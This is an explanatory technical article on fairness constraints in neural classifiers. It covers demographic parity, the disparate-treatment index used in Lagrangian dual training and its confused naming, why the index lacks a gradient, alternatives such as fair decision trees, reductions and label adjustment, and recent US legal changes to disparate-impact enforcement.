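# Disparate-treatment constraints in neural classifiers: Lagrangian penalties and a differentiable surrogate

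## Classifiers, protected groups and positive rates

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants likely to repay and those likely to default. It can give the favourable answer to a much larger share of one group than of another, for example to a larger share of men than of women, or of white applicants than of Black applicants. One remedy is to limit that gap during training, so that the network learns to predict while keeping the gap small. Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020) did this in *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* with Lagrangian multipliers, a tool from mathematical optimisation. They described the goal as minimising "disparate treatment", a term from discrimination law, although the gap they measured is closer to what lawyers call disparate impact.

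### A lender's network

A lender, for example, might have records of 1,000 past borrowers. Each record holds some features (income, debts, length of credit history, postcode) and a label, which is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not. The lender wants a network that predicts the label from the features, so it can decide on new applicants.

The network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes one person's features and returns a score between 0 and 1, which the lender can read roughly as the chance of repayment. A threshold, usually 0.5, turns the score into a prediction. If the score is above the threshold, the prediction is positive and the lender approves the loan; if it is below, the lender refuses. Applicants who score 0.51 and 0.99 are therefore both approved, while one who scores 0.49 is refused. The threshold can also change. In *Machine Learning Fairness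 Notions*, a survey of fairness definitions, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) note that a lender's threshold may rise or fall with the economy, and warn that checking fairness at only one threshold may then mislead.

Training starts from a loss, a number that grows as the scores get further from the labels. Fioretto and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no questions. The loss is −log(score) for a person who repaid and −log(1 − score) for a person who defaulted. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the person repaid and about 2.30 if the person defaulted, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

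Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step; Fioretto and colleagues used 0.001 in their fairness experiments. Programs usually compute the gradient on a batch of perhaps 50 records rather than on all of them, update the weights, and go on to the next batch. One full pass through the data is an epoch. With 1,000 records and batches of 50, an epoch contains 20 updates, and 100 epochs, the number used in those experiments, contain 2,000.

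This training works only because a small change in a weight makes a small change in the loss. The loss adds up individual errors without regard to group, so a network can reduce it while treating members of one group much worse than members of another.

### Groups, base rates and demographic parity

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, gender or age, that divides people into the groups whose treatment is at issue. In US lending, statute sets the list. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) repeats it: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of certain consumer rights.

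Suppose the lender's 1,000 people fall into two groups, A and B, and that the trained network makes these predictions about them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 400 |
| Repaid (true label positive) | 420 | 240 |
| Approved (prediction positive) | 360 | 160 |
| Approved and repaid | 320 | 140 |
| Base rate | 70% | 60% |
| Positive rate | 60% | 40% |

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive, and its positive rate is the share the network predicts to be positive. Demographic parity requires positive rates to be equal across groups. Here they differ by 20 percentage points, so the network fails it.

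The lender could reach parity by approving 80 more people from group B, which brings both groups to 60%, or 120 fewer from group A, which brings both to 40%. It could also keep the total at 520 by approving 52% of each group, or 312 people from A and 208 from B. All three options satisfy demographic parity, regardless of which members of each group get the loans. Makhlouf and colleagues describe how a prejudiced decision-maker could exploit this by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other while keeping the rates equal.

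A more basic difficulty is that the groups have different base rates. A network that made no errors would approve the 420 and the 240 people who repaid, for positive rates of 70% and 60%, and would still miss parity by 10 points. Google's glossary of fairness terms gives a starker example, in which a university receives 100 applicants from each of two nations, with 90 qualified applicants from the first and 10 from the second. The university admits half of the qualified applicants from each nation, which meets a different standard, equality of opportunity, but it admits 48% of all applicants from the first nation and 14% from the second.

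Whether differing base rates count against demographic parity depends mostly on how far one trusts the labels. If "repaid" accurately records what each borrower did, then equalizing approval rates means approving some people who will default or refusing some who would repay. But many labels record someone's past decision. Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, give the example of a company that has never promoted its women, although they perform as well as the men. The women's base rate in that company's data is zero, whatever their merit. A network that matched those labels perfectly would never promote women, and a constraint on positive rates would at least work against that.

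### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating otherwise similar people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means unequal outcomes across groups, which can occur even when the decision rule does not use that attribute.

A made-up hiring table in the survey by Makhlouf and colleagues illustrates both disparate treatment and disparate impact. It lists scores for five women and seven men, and the system hires anyone who scores at least 0.5. One woman and one man have the same education, experience, age (26) and marital status, but she scores 0.1 and is rejected, while he scores 0.5 and is hired. This looks like disparate treatment, since only their gender differs. Overall, the system hires four of the seven men (57%) and two of the five women (40%), a gap that could support an initial claim of disparate impact. Giving both the matched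 man and woman a score of 0.1 would remove the apparent disparate treatment, but it would only narrow the gap in hiring rates to 43% for men and 40% for women.

The legal weight of the two ideas is changing, at least for American lenders. The US Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing, but it has never ruled on them in credit. The regulations under the credit act allowed for them for decades, until the CFPB reversed that position in its April 2026 rule on the ground that the act's text has no language about effects. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a client note from the law firm Husch Blackwell, gives 21 July 2026 as the rule's effective date. Two organisations sued on 29 October to stop the change, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which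 is representing them. The Bureau also argued that fear of disparate-impact claims may lead lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies, and a lender that trains a network to equalise positive rates has to do something of that kind.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Removing the protected attribute from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, prevents the network from using the attribute directly. It generally does not equalise the positive rates, and the lender's figures show why.

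Suppose the lender deletes the group column but keeps the postcode. Applicants live in either the north or the south of the city, and the network approves 70% of those from the north and 30% of those from the south, whichever group they belong to.

| Approved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North | 315 of 450 | 70 of 100 |
| South | 45 of 150 | 90 of 300 |
| Whole city | 360 of 600 | 160 of 400 |

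Within each half of the city the network treats the groups identically. Over the whole city the positive rates are 60% and 40%, exactly as before, because three quarters of group A live in the north and only a quarter of group B do. With a single two-valued feature like this, the gap is a simple product:

gap = (share of A in the north − share of B in the north) × (approval rate in the north − approval rate in the south)

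which comes to 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. It disappears only if the groups are spread over the city in the same proportions, or if the postcode makes no difference to approval. The second is unlikely when the postcode helps to predict repayment, since low loss is what training rewards.

A feature that stands in for a protected attribute in this way is a proxy. Sharma (2026), of the loan company Upstart, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper on lending. One difficulty with deleting proxies as well is finding them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a combination of features can reveal the attribute even when no single feature does, as a person's browsing history can reveal gender. Sharma adds that an overall correlation can miss a feature that identifies only part of a group. For example, a flag that is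 0 for everyone outside the group and 1 for a few people inside it has a weak overall correlation with group membership, but the network can use it to identify those few with certainty.

The other problem is that proxies often help predict the label. Length of credit history tracks age, but it also helps predict repayment, so deleting it reduces accuracy. Credit scores also differ between demographic groups, and lenders and regulators have generally agreed to keep using them, as Sharma notes. A lender that deleted every feature correlated with group membership might have little left to predict with.

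There is evidence on the other side. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* found that deleting the protected attribute did better than explicit fairness interventions in a simulated loan market. <br>

The data are the most likely explanation. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) suggests that its synthetic applicants may have had weaker links between protected attributes and other features than real applicants do, and it advises caution for that reason. The first factor in the formula above was perhaps small to begin with. Deleting the attribute can be good enough where proxies are weak, but to check whether they are, a lender would have to measure the positive rates, which requires the deleted column.

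### Where to intervene

If deleting the protected attribute does not close the gap in positive rates, a method has to act on the gap more directly. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 341 publications and sorted their methods by the stage at which they intervene. It counted 123 publications that worked on the training data, 212 on the training itself and 56 on the finished network, with some publications in more than one of these counts.

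Changing the data can mean altering labels or giving some records more weight in the loss. The lender might give extra weight to people in group B who repaid. This is convenient because it doesn't require changing the training program, but Aghaei and colleagues object that it cannot remove bias that comes from the algorithm rather than the data.

Corrections made after training usually change the decision thresholds. The lender could keep group A's threshold at 0.5 and lower group B's until it approves 240 people in group B instead of 160. This equalises the approval rates without retraining, but two applicants with the same score can then get different decisions because of their group, which is disparate treatment.

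Methods that act during training change what the network learns. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) cites one design in which a second network, an adversary, is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first network's output. Adding a penalty for unfairness to the loss is simpler and more common. Computing the penalty requires each person's group during training, but whether the finished network also needs it depends on the design.

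Fioretto and colleagues' method uses this kind of penalty. It measures unfairness as the absolute difference between the two groups' positive rates, which is 0.20 for the lender. Gradient descent cannot reduce this difference directly, because the number of approvals changes in whole steps rather than smoothly as the network's weights change. During training, the method therefore uses a surrogate that does change smoothly, the difference between the two groups' average scores. It multiplies this difference by a coefficient called the multiplier and adds the result to the loss. The multiplier starts at zero and rises after each epoch in proportion to the remaining difference, so the penalty for a given difference keeps growing as long as the groups' averages differ.

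Fioretto and colleagues named this scheme the Lagrangian dual framework, and fairness is only a small part of their paper. They began with engineering problems. One set of networks predicted how much power each generator on an electricity grid should produce, under constraints such as Kirchhoff's laws of current, and another predicted compressor settings for gas pipelines within pressure limits. A third application was transprecision computing, which saves energy by storing numbers with fewer bits. The network predicted the resulting error, under the constraint that using more bits should never increase the predicted error.

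The grid and pipeline constraints apply to each prediction separately. For example, a single proposed setting can be checked against the pressure limits on its own. The fairness constraint instead compares predictions with each other, as the constraint on bits does with pairs. A single applicant's score cannot violate demographic parity, so both the lender and the training program must compare many applicants from both groups to detect a violation.

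## The disparate-treatment index and its name

In *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*, Fioretto and colleagues call the gap between two groups' positive rates the disparate-treatment index, or DT index:

DT = | (positive predictions in A ÷ people in A) − (positive predictions in B ÷ people in B) |

If a network makes 40 positive predictions for the 100 people in group A and 10 for the 50 people in group B, the positive rates are 0.40 and 0.20, and the index is the difference between them, 0.20. The index is 0 when the rates are equal and 1 when everyone in one group and no one in the other gets a positive prediction.

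The printed formula has vertical bars around the counts, where they mean "the number of", but not around the difference. Read literally, it gives 0.20 with group A first and −0.20 with group B first. A program that minimised the literal version would not stop at parity, because pushing the first group's rate further below the second's would keep lowering the result. Fioretto and colleagues wanted equal rates, so they must have meant the absolute difference.

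They credited the index to Aghaei and colleagues, whose paper on decision trees has one index for disparate impact and another for disparate treatment (DT). The DT index is half the disparate-impact index.

### Separate indices for impact and treatment

For Aghaei and colleagues, a decision process is free of disparate impact if learning a person's group does not change the probability of any outcome. Their Disparate Impact Discrimination Index (DIDI) adds up the departures from that condition:

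DIDI = sum over outcomes y and groups g of | share of everyone with outcome y − share of group g with outcome y |

In the example above, 50 of the 150 people get a positive prediction, a rate of 0.333. Group A's rate is 0.067 above that and group B's is 0.133 below it, and these deviations add up to 0.20. The negative predictions contribute the same amount, so DIDI is 0.40, twice the DT index.

This holds for any two groups and any yes-or-no prediction. Let p_A and p_B be the positive rates and a the fraction of people who belong to group A. The overall rate is p = a·p_A + (1 − a)·p_B, and therefore

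p_A − p = (1 − a)(p_A − p_B)

p_B − p = −a(p_A − p_B)

Their absolute values add up to |p_A − p_B|, regardless of group size. Each negative rate is one minus the corresponding positive rate, so the negative predictions add another |p_A − p_B|.

Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, derive the same factor differently. They code group membership as 0 or 1 and show that DIDI is twice the absolute slope of a straight line fitted to the predictions. They add that the factor cancels when the limit on DIDI is a fraction of its original level. With more than two groups, the relation no longer holds. Three groups of equal size with positive rates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 have a DIDI of 0.8, although the largest gap between any two is 0.3.

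Disparate treatment requires a narrower comparison. Aghaei and colleagues say that a process is free of it if group membership makes no difference among people with the same unprotected features. Real data rarely contain two people who match on everything, so their Disparate Treatment Discrimination Index (DTDI) compares people who are merely similar. For each person j, it takes a weighted share of the people with a given outcome, in which those who resemble j count for more:

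share of y around j = (sum of w(i, j) over people i with outcome y) ÷ (sum of w(i, j) over all people i)

DTDI = sum over people j, outcomes y and groups g of | share of y around j among everyone − share of y around j within group g |

The weight w(i, j) can be any function that does not rise with the distance between the unprotected features of i and j. Aghaei and colleagues suggest, for example, a weight of 1 for the k people nearest to j and 0 for everyone else.

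The lender's postcode example, with 70% approved in the north of the city and 30% in the south, shows how far the indices can diverge. Let w be 1 for two people from the same half of the city and 0 otherwise. Around any northern applicant, the share approved is 70% among everyone, within group A and within group B. In the south, all three shares are 30%. DTDI is therefore 0, while the DT index is 0.20 and DIDI is 0.40.

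That result depends on the weights. If everyone gets equal weight, the shares around j are the same for every j, and DTDI equals DIDI multiplied by the number of people. Between these two cases, the weights determine which group differences count as differences between similar people.

A network that does not receive the protected attribute automatically meets the strict definition, because two people who match on all the other features get the same score. Aghaei and colleagues removed the protected features before training in every method they compared, but still used DTDI to measure discrimination. In those models, it could detect only differences among people who were similar but not identical, such as slightly higher incomes in one group than in the other within the same neighbourhood of data points.

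### How the name outlived the definition

Fioretto, Mak and colleagues (2020) began with the stricter idea of disparate treatment. In the first version of *A Lagrangian Dual Framework for Deep Neural Networks with Constraints*, from January 2020, they defined it much as Aghaei and colleagues had and reported DTDI in their fairness experiments.

Fioretto and colleagues described the weight in DTDI as the edit distance between two people's features, roughly the number of changes that would turn one record into the other. Edit distance grows as people become less alike, so using it as a weight would give the least similar pairs the most influence, the opposite of what the index requires. Their wording may just be loose.

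The training constraint is harder to reconcile with the name "disparate treatment". The January version proposed an extra network for each group, whose output on that group had to equal the main network's output on the whole dataset. Those outputs cover different numbers of people, so they can be equal only in some summary such as an average or a rate. The constraint therefore compares groups rather than similar individuals. That version's introduction also gave "no disparate impact" as its example of a fairness constraint.

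The April 2020 version replaced DTDI with the difference in positive rates. It kept the name "disparate treatment", the credit to Aghaei and colleagues, and a remark that the index estimates a conditional expectation with a locally weighted average. That remark fits DTDI, but the new formula weights everyone in a group equally. The switch may have been made partly to reduce computation. DTDI compares every person with every other, which takes 900 million weights for a dataset of 30,000 people, while the DT index needs four counts.

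Lombardi, who co-wrote the paper, later used the standard term in a 2023 article with Giuliani and Misino, which treats DIDI as a measure of disparate impact. But the confusion persists. *Responsible Uplift Modeling* (Idan and Li, 2025), a paper on marketing models, places demographic parity in "the disparate-treatment context", although it defines disparate impact by a policy's effects.

### Zero index, unequal treatment

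The wrong name can mislead in both directions. Suppose the 150 people in the first example have these scores.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 30 | 30 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the lender approves 40 of the 100 people in group A and 10 of the 50 in group B. The DT index is 0.20, but people with equal scores get equal decisions.

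Now the lender lowers group B's threshold to 0.4 and leaves group A's at 0.5. It approves 20 of the 50 people in group B, so both positive rates are 40% and the DT index falls to zero. But among the 40 people who score 0.45, it approves all 10 from group B and refuses all 30 from group A.

DTDI changes in the opposite direction. If only people with equal scores count as similar, it is 0 with the single threshold. With separate thresholds, 25% of all people who score 0.45 are approved, but 0% of those in group A and 100% of those in group B. For each person with that score, the two groups' departures from the overall share add up to 1 for approvals and 1 for refusals, so the 40 people contribute 80 in total. The formula doesn't divide by the number of people, so a larger dataset gives a larger DTDI. The January version reported values no higher than about 1.6 on thousands of people, so it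 presumably took an average.

Conversely, a single rule can produce a large index. If 75% of group A's applicants and 25% of group B's live in the north of a city, a lender that approved every applicant from the north and refused every applicant from the south would have a DT index of 0.50. Yet the rule never refers to group, and it treats applicants from the same part of the city alike.

### What the terms mean in law

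In US law, disparate treatment depends on intent. Idan and Li describe it as a decision that intentionally relies on a protected characteristic. DTDI therefore does not match the legal concept exactly either. If the lender had chosen the postcode rule to keep out group B, that would be intentional discrimination, even with a DTDI of zero.

Disparate impact concerns effects. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, holding that an employer whose test screens out a protected group must show that the test relates to the job, even if the employer meant no harm. Congress added disparate impact to Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts.

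A gap in outcomes is only the start of such a case. Idan and Li set out the usual test in three steps:

1. The policy affects a protected group disproportionately.
2. The policy lacks a substantial justification in a legitimate goal.
3. Even if it has one, the challenger can still win by showing a feasible alternative with less adverse effect.

The DT index is relevant to the first step, where employment regulators have used a different measure, the ratio of the two rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate below 80% of the comparison group's is a warning sign. Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, describe the rule as an initial screening tool, so failing it does not by itself establish discrimination.

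Rates of 40% and 20% give a ratio of 0.50, which fails the four-fifths rule. The rule and the DT index can disagree because the rule uses the ratio of the two rates and the index uses their difference. Rates of 95% and 77% pass the rule with a ratio of 0.81, although the DT index is 0.18. Rates of 5% and 3% fail it with a ratio of 0.60, although the DT index is only 0.02. An employer that hires few of its applicants could therefore have a low index and still fail the rule.

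### Enforcement since 2025

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025 to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order tells all agencies to give this enforcement low priority. The order also instructs the Attorney General to repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which covers racial discrimination in federally funded programmes.

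The CFPB's April 2026 rule on lending was part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact. The Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to its spring 2026 report to Congress (summarised in Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate impact in August, arguing that cases without evidence of intent exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

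Employment is different because disparate impact is in the statute itself. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the office would limit disparate impact to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that aptitude tests and background checks relate to the job.

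Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since submitted a proposal for White House review to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

None of this repeals a statute, and courts do not have to accept the agencies' readings. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether they will accept the CFPB's. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate-impact claims survive under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws. Mortgage lenders therefore still have reason to watch their positive rates. For credit cards, personal loans and most car loans, the remaining risk comes mainly from state law.

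### What the index leaves out

The DT index uses only predictions and group membership. It ignores the true labels, so it can't show why the positive rates differ. A group's positive rate depends on its base rate and on how the network treats people with each label:

positive rate = base rate × (share of true positives approved) + (1 − base rate) × (share of true negatives approved)

Aghaei and colleagues prove that if the true labels show no disparate impact and the network's error rates are the same in every group, its predictions show no disparate impact either. A gap in positive rates must therefore come from different base rates, different error rates or both.

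Both the base rates and the network's errors contributed to the gap for the lender with 1,000 past borrowers. The network approved 76% of group A's repayers and 22% of its defaulters, but only 58% of group B's repayers and 12.5% of its defaulters. If it had applied group A's percentages to group B, it would have approved about 55% of group B instead of 40%. The gap would have been about 5 points rather than 20, so most of it came from the network's errors. The index would still be 0.20 if most of the gap had come from the base rates instead.

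The index can also be zero when error rates differ between groups. Aghaei and colleagues mention a breast cancer classifier that misses the disease more often in Black patients than in white patients. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, and the classifier flags 100 patients in each group. The DT index is zero. But if the classifier flags 90 of the white patients with cancer and only 50 of the Black patients with cancer, it misses 10% of cases among white patients and 50% among Black patients.

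The index also doesn't measure whether a disparity is justified. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out a promotion test for firefighters because white and Hispanic candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who would have benefited from the test. Briscoe and Gebremedhin illustrate the problem with invented figures in which the test would promote one of six candidates from one group and eight of 18 from the other. All but one of those nine candidates are qualified. The test has a DT index of 0.28, and discarding it and promoting nobody reduces the index to zero.

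Briscoe and Gebremedhin propose a measure that compares each group's positive rate with its base rate and then takes the difference between the groups. In their example it is −0.06 with the test and 0.22 without it, so it favours keeping the test. But it relies on the labels being right. The DT index needs no labels, so a lender can also compute it for new applicants whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

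## Why the index has no usable gradient

Gradient descent cannot lower the DT index, because a slight change in the network's weights usually changes no predictions and so leaves the index the same.

The reason lies in the threshold. Let step(s) be 1 if a score s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The positive rate of a group of n people is the average of their steps:

positive rate = [step(s₁) + step(s₂) + … + step(sₙ)] ÷ n

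Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, write positive rates this way and use them to express many other goals, such as a minimum accuracy for every group. All of these goals share the same difficulty. By the chain rule, the slope of the positive rate with respect to one weight is

average over the group of (slope of the step at the person's score) × (slope of the score with respect to the weight)

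The step function that turns scores into predictions has zero slope on both sides of 0.5. The chain rule multiplies this slope by the score's derivative with respect to a weight, so the product is zero even when the score responds strongly to that weight. For example, if the score nearest the threshold is 0.475, any change that moves scores by less than 0.025 changes no predictions. The slope is undefined only when someone's score is exactly 0.5, which happens for very few settings of the weights, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

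### Ten applicants

Suppose a network has one adjustable weight, b. Each applicant has a fixed number x, and the score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x + b)), which is above 0.5 exactly when x + b is above 0. The values of x are 2.0, 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and −1.0 in group A, and 1.2, 0.5, −0.1, −0.9 and −1.5 in group B.

| b | Approved in A | Approved in B | DT index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
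| 0.10 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.11 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| 1.20 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.2 |

Raising b from 0 to 0.11 would halve the index, but the gradient at b = 0 is zero, so it doesn't indicate this drop. Just past b = 0.10, one applicant in group B crosses the threshold and the index drops by 0.2 at once. The slope to the right of b = 0.10 is −200 when measured over a distance of 0.001 and −2,000 over 0.0001. Its magnitude keeps growing as the distance shrinks, so the index has no finite slope there.

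A larger dataset doesn't give the index a usable gradient. With 10,000 people in each group, each person who crosses the decision threshold changes the index by only 0.0001, so a graph of the index would look smooth from a distance. But gradient descent uses the slope at a single point, which is still zero.

### Jumps and kinks

The index is not differentiable with respect to the model's parameters, which is why Fioretto and colleagues replaced it. The problem is more serious than that, since many functions that are not differentiable everywhere cause little trouble in training.

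The absolute value in the index, |d|, has slope −1 when d is negative and 1 when d is positive. It has a kink at 0, where no single slope is correct. Training programs use a subgradient there instead, which is the slope of any line that touches the graph at that point and never rises above it. For |d| at 0, this can be any value from −1 to 1, and programs commonly use 0. Everywhere else, the ordinary slope gives the right direction. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks that outputs max(0, t), has the same kind of kink.

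|d| has a kink at zero, and its slope keeps the same magnitude however small d becomes, so updates of a fixed size can overshoot zero and oscillate around it. Smaller steps late in training reduce this.

In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) limited differences in the groups' average loss, which is continuous, because positive rates are piecewise constant and therefore unsuitable for gradient-based methods. Training usually copes with kinks in practice, but even for continuous constraints they found no algorithm with a convergence guarantee that covers neural networks in general.

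### Adding the index to the loss

If a lender adds the raw index to the loss, the gradient becomes

gradient of (loss + multiplier × index) = gradient of loss + multiplier × 0

The weight updates are therefore the same with a multiplier of 1 as with a multiplier of a million. In PyTorch, the result of comparing a score with 0.5 carries no gradient, so the program runs without an error message and trains an unconstrained network. A rule that raises the multiplier would still work, because it needs only the value of the index, but the larger multiplier would not change the weight updates.

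Accuracy has no usable gradient either, because it is also an average of step functions. This is why classifiers are trained on cross-entropy, which falls as a score moves towards the correct label, even before the prediction changes.

### Searching over decision trees

One way to keep the exact index is to train a decision tree without gradient descent. The tree sorts applicants by a short series of questions, such as whether income exceeds some amount, and everyone who reaches the same end point, or leaf, gets the same prediction. Aghaei and colleagues wrote the search for the best tree as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 record which feature each question uses and which leaf each person reaches.

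A group's positive rate is a sum of 0s and 1s divided by a constant, which a mixed-integer program can represent exactly. The solver typically starts by letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values. Solving this easier problem gives a bound on how good any tree in one part of the search could be, and the solver discards that part if it has already found a better tree. This method doesn't require the gradient of the index.

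The search is slow. Aghaei and colleagues reported these average times, with samples of 1,000 to 5,000 people:

| Dataset | Fair decision tree | Fair logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Default (Taiwanese credit cards) | 18,421 s | 18.43 s |
| Adult (US census incomes) | 15,945 s | 16.04 s |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 18,162 s | 7.59 s |

The trees took about 1,000 times as long on the first two datasets and 2,400 times as long on COMPAS. Aghaei and colleagues set a limit of five hours (18,000 seconds). The averages for Default and COMPAS are slightly above that, so most of those runs probably stopped at the limit, before the solver could prove that its tree was the best.

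These times may be longer than the DT index would need, because all the runs penalised DTDI, which takes far more computation. Aghaei and colleagues also point out that training is rarely urgent in such settings, and that a finished tree makes a prediction in milliseconds.

Jo, Aghaei and colleagues later found a faster formulation and applied it to the gap in positive rates itself (*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, 2022). They replaced the penalty with a hard limit δ, using two linear constraints that require the gap and its negative each to be at most δ. The resulting trees consistently reached almost full parity on the training problem, which the competing methods rarely did. At the same level of disparity, the trees were on average about 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best complex models.

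A neural network doesn't fit into a linear program of this kind, because the weights in each layer multiply outputs that depend on the weights in earlier layers. Jo and colleagues limited their trees to at most three questions per person, so a tree has no more than eight leaves. Such a small tree may be an advantage for a lender that must explain its refusals.

### Reweighting and retraining

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that can keep the network. The method relies on each approval changing a group's positive rate by a fixed amount, whichever member receives it. A penalty on the gap is therefore equivalent to raising or lowering the loss for each approval.

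For the lender with 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, suppose the penalty is a multiplier of 0.12 times the difference between A's positive rate and B's (A minus B). One mistake raises the overall error rate by 1/1,000, while one approval raises A's positive rate by 1/600 or B's by 1/400. An approval in group A therefore raises the penalty by the equivalent of 0.12 × 1,000/600 = 0.2 mistakes, and an approval in group B lowers it by the equivalent of 0.12 × 1,000/400 = 0.3 mistakes.

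| | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Label for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 1 | 0.2 | approve | 0.8 |
| A, defaulted | 0 | 1.2 | refuse | 1.2 |
| B, repaid | 1 | −0.3 | approve | 1.3 |
| B, defaulted | 0 | 0.7 | refuse | 0.7 |

The label is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. The result is an ordinary classification problem with weighted mistakes, which many existing training programs can handle. With a multiplier of 0.48, the discount in group B rises to 1.2. Approving a defaulter from group B then has a cost of −0.2, so the label changes to "approve", with a weight of 0.2.

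The right multipliers aren't known in advance, so the algorithm trains a classifier, measures the exact positive rates, adjusts the multipliers and trains again. The finished classifiers don't need the protected attribute.

Cotter and colleagues object that this approach sidesteps the difficulty with gradients, because the theory assumes a solver that can find nearly the best classifier for each weighted problem. The objection is fair, since the number of weighted mistakes is itself a sum of step functions. A neural network would have to minimise a smoother loss instead, such as weighted cross-entropy, and the guarantee would then depend on how well minimising that loss also minimises the weighted mistakes.

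The method also produces a collection of classifiers instead of a single one. It draws one at random for each decision, and the limit on the gap applies to the average over those draws. Randomising can improve the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In the ten-applicant example, no single classifier can approve exactly half of group B, but an even mix of one that approves two people and one that approves three does so on average. But two applicants with identical records can get different decisions by chance.

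Repeated training is another cost. For two groups, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at most

16 × B² × log(5) ÷ ν²

where B caps the total size of the multipliers and ν is the tolerance at which the algorithm stops. With B = 10 and ν = 0.1, the optimisation can leave each group's rate up to 0.12 further from the overall rate than the chosen limit allows, and the bound is about 258,000 rounds. This is a worst case, and the algorithm stops as soon as it reaches the tolerance. But each round is a complete training run. At the 100 epochs that Fioretto and colleagues used, even 50 rounds would take 5,000 epochs. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which are usually much quicker to train.

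They also offer a version without randomness, which tries a grid of multiplier values and keeps the classifier with the best trade-off. With two groups the grid has one dimension, because the charge in one group determines the discount in the other. On new data this version closely matched the randomised one. With four groups the grid has three dimensions, which they considered too computationally demanding.

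### Adjusting the labels

*Teaching the Old Dog New Tricks* (Detassis, Lombardi and Milano, 2020) introduced Moving Targets, a method that also retrains the network but changes only its training labels. It first trains the network normally. If the predictions violate the fairness limit, a solver looks for new labels that meet the limit exactly while staying close to both the true labels and the current predictions. The network then trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats.

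Suppose four of the five people in group A repaid and two of the five in group B did, and the limit on the gap is 0.2. The network approves everyone in group A and, in group B, the two who repaid and one who defaulted. Changing that defaulter's label to "repaid" reduces the gap in the labels from 0.4 to 0.2. It adds one disagreement with the true labels but removes one with the network's predictions. Changing a repayer's label in group A would also meet the limit, but it would add a disagreement with both. The solver therefore changes the approved defaulter's label.

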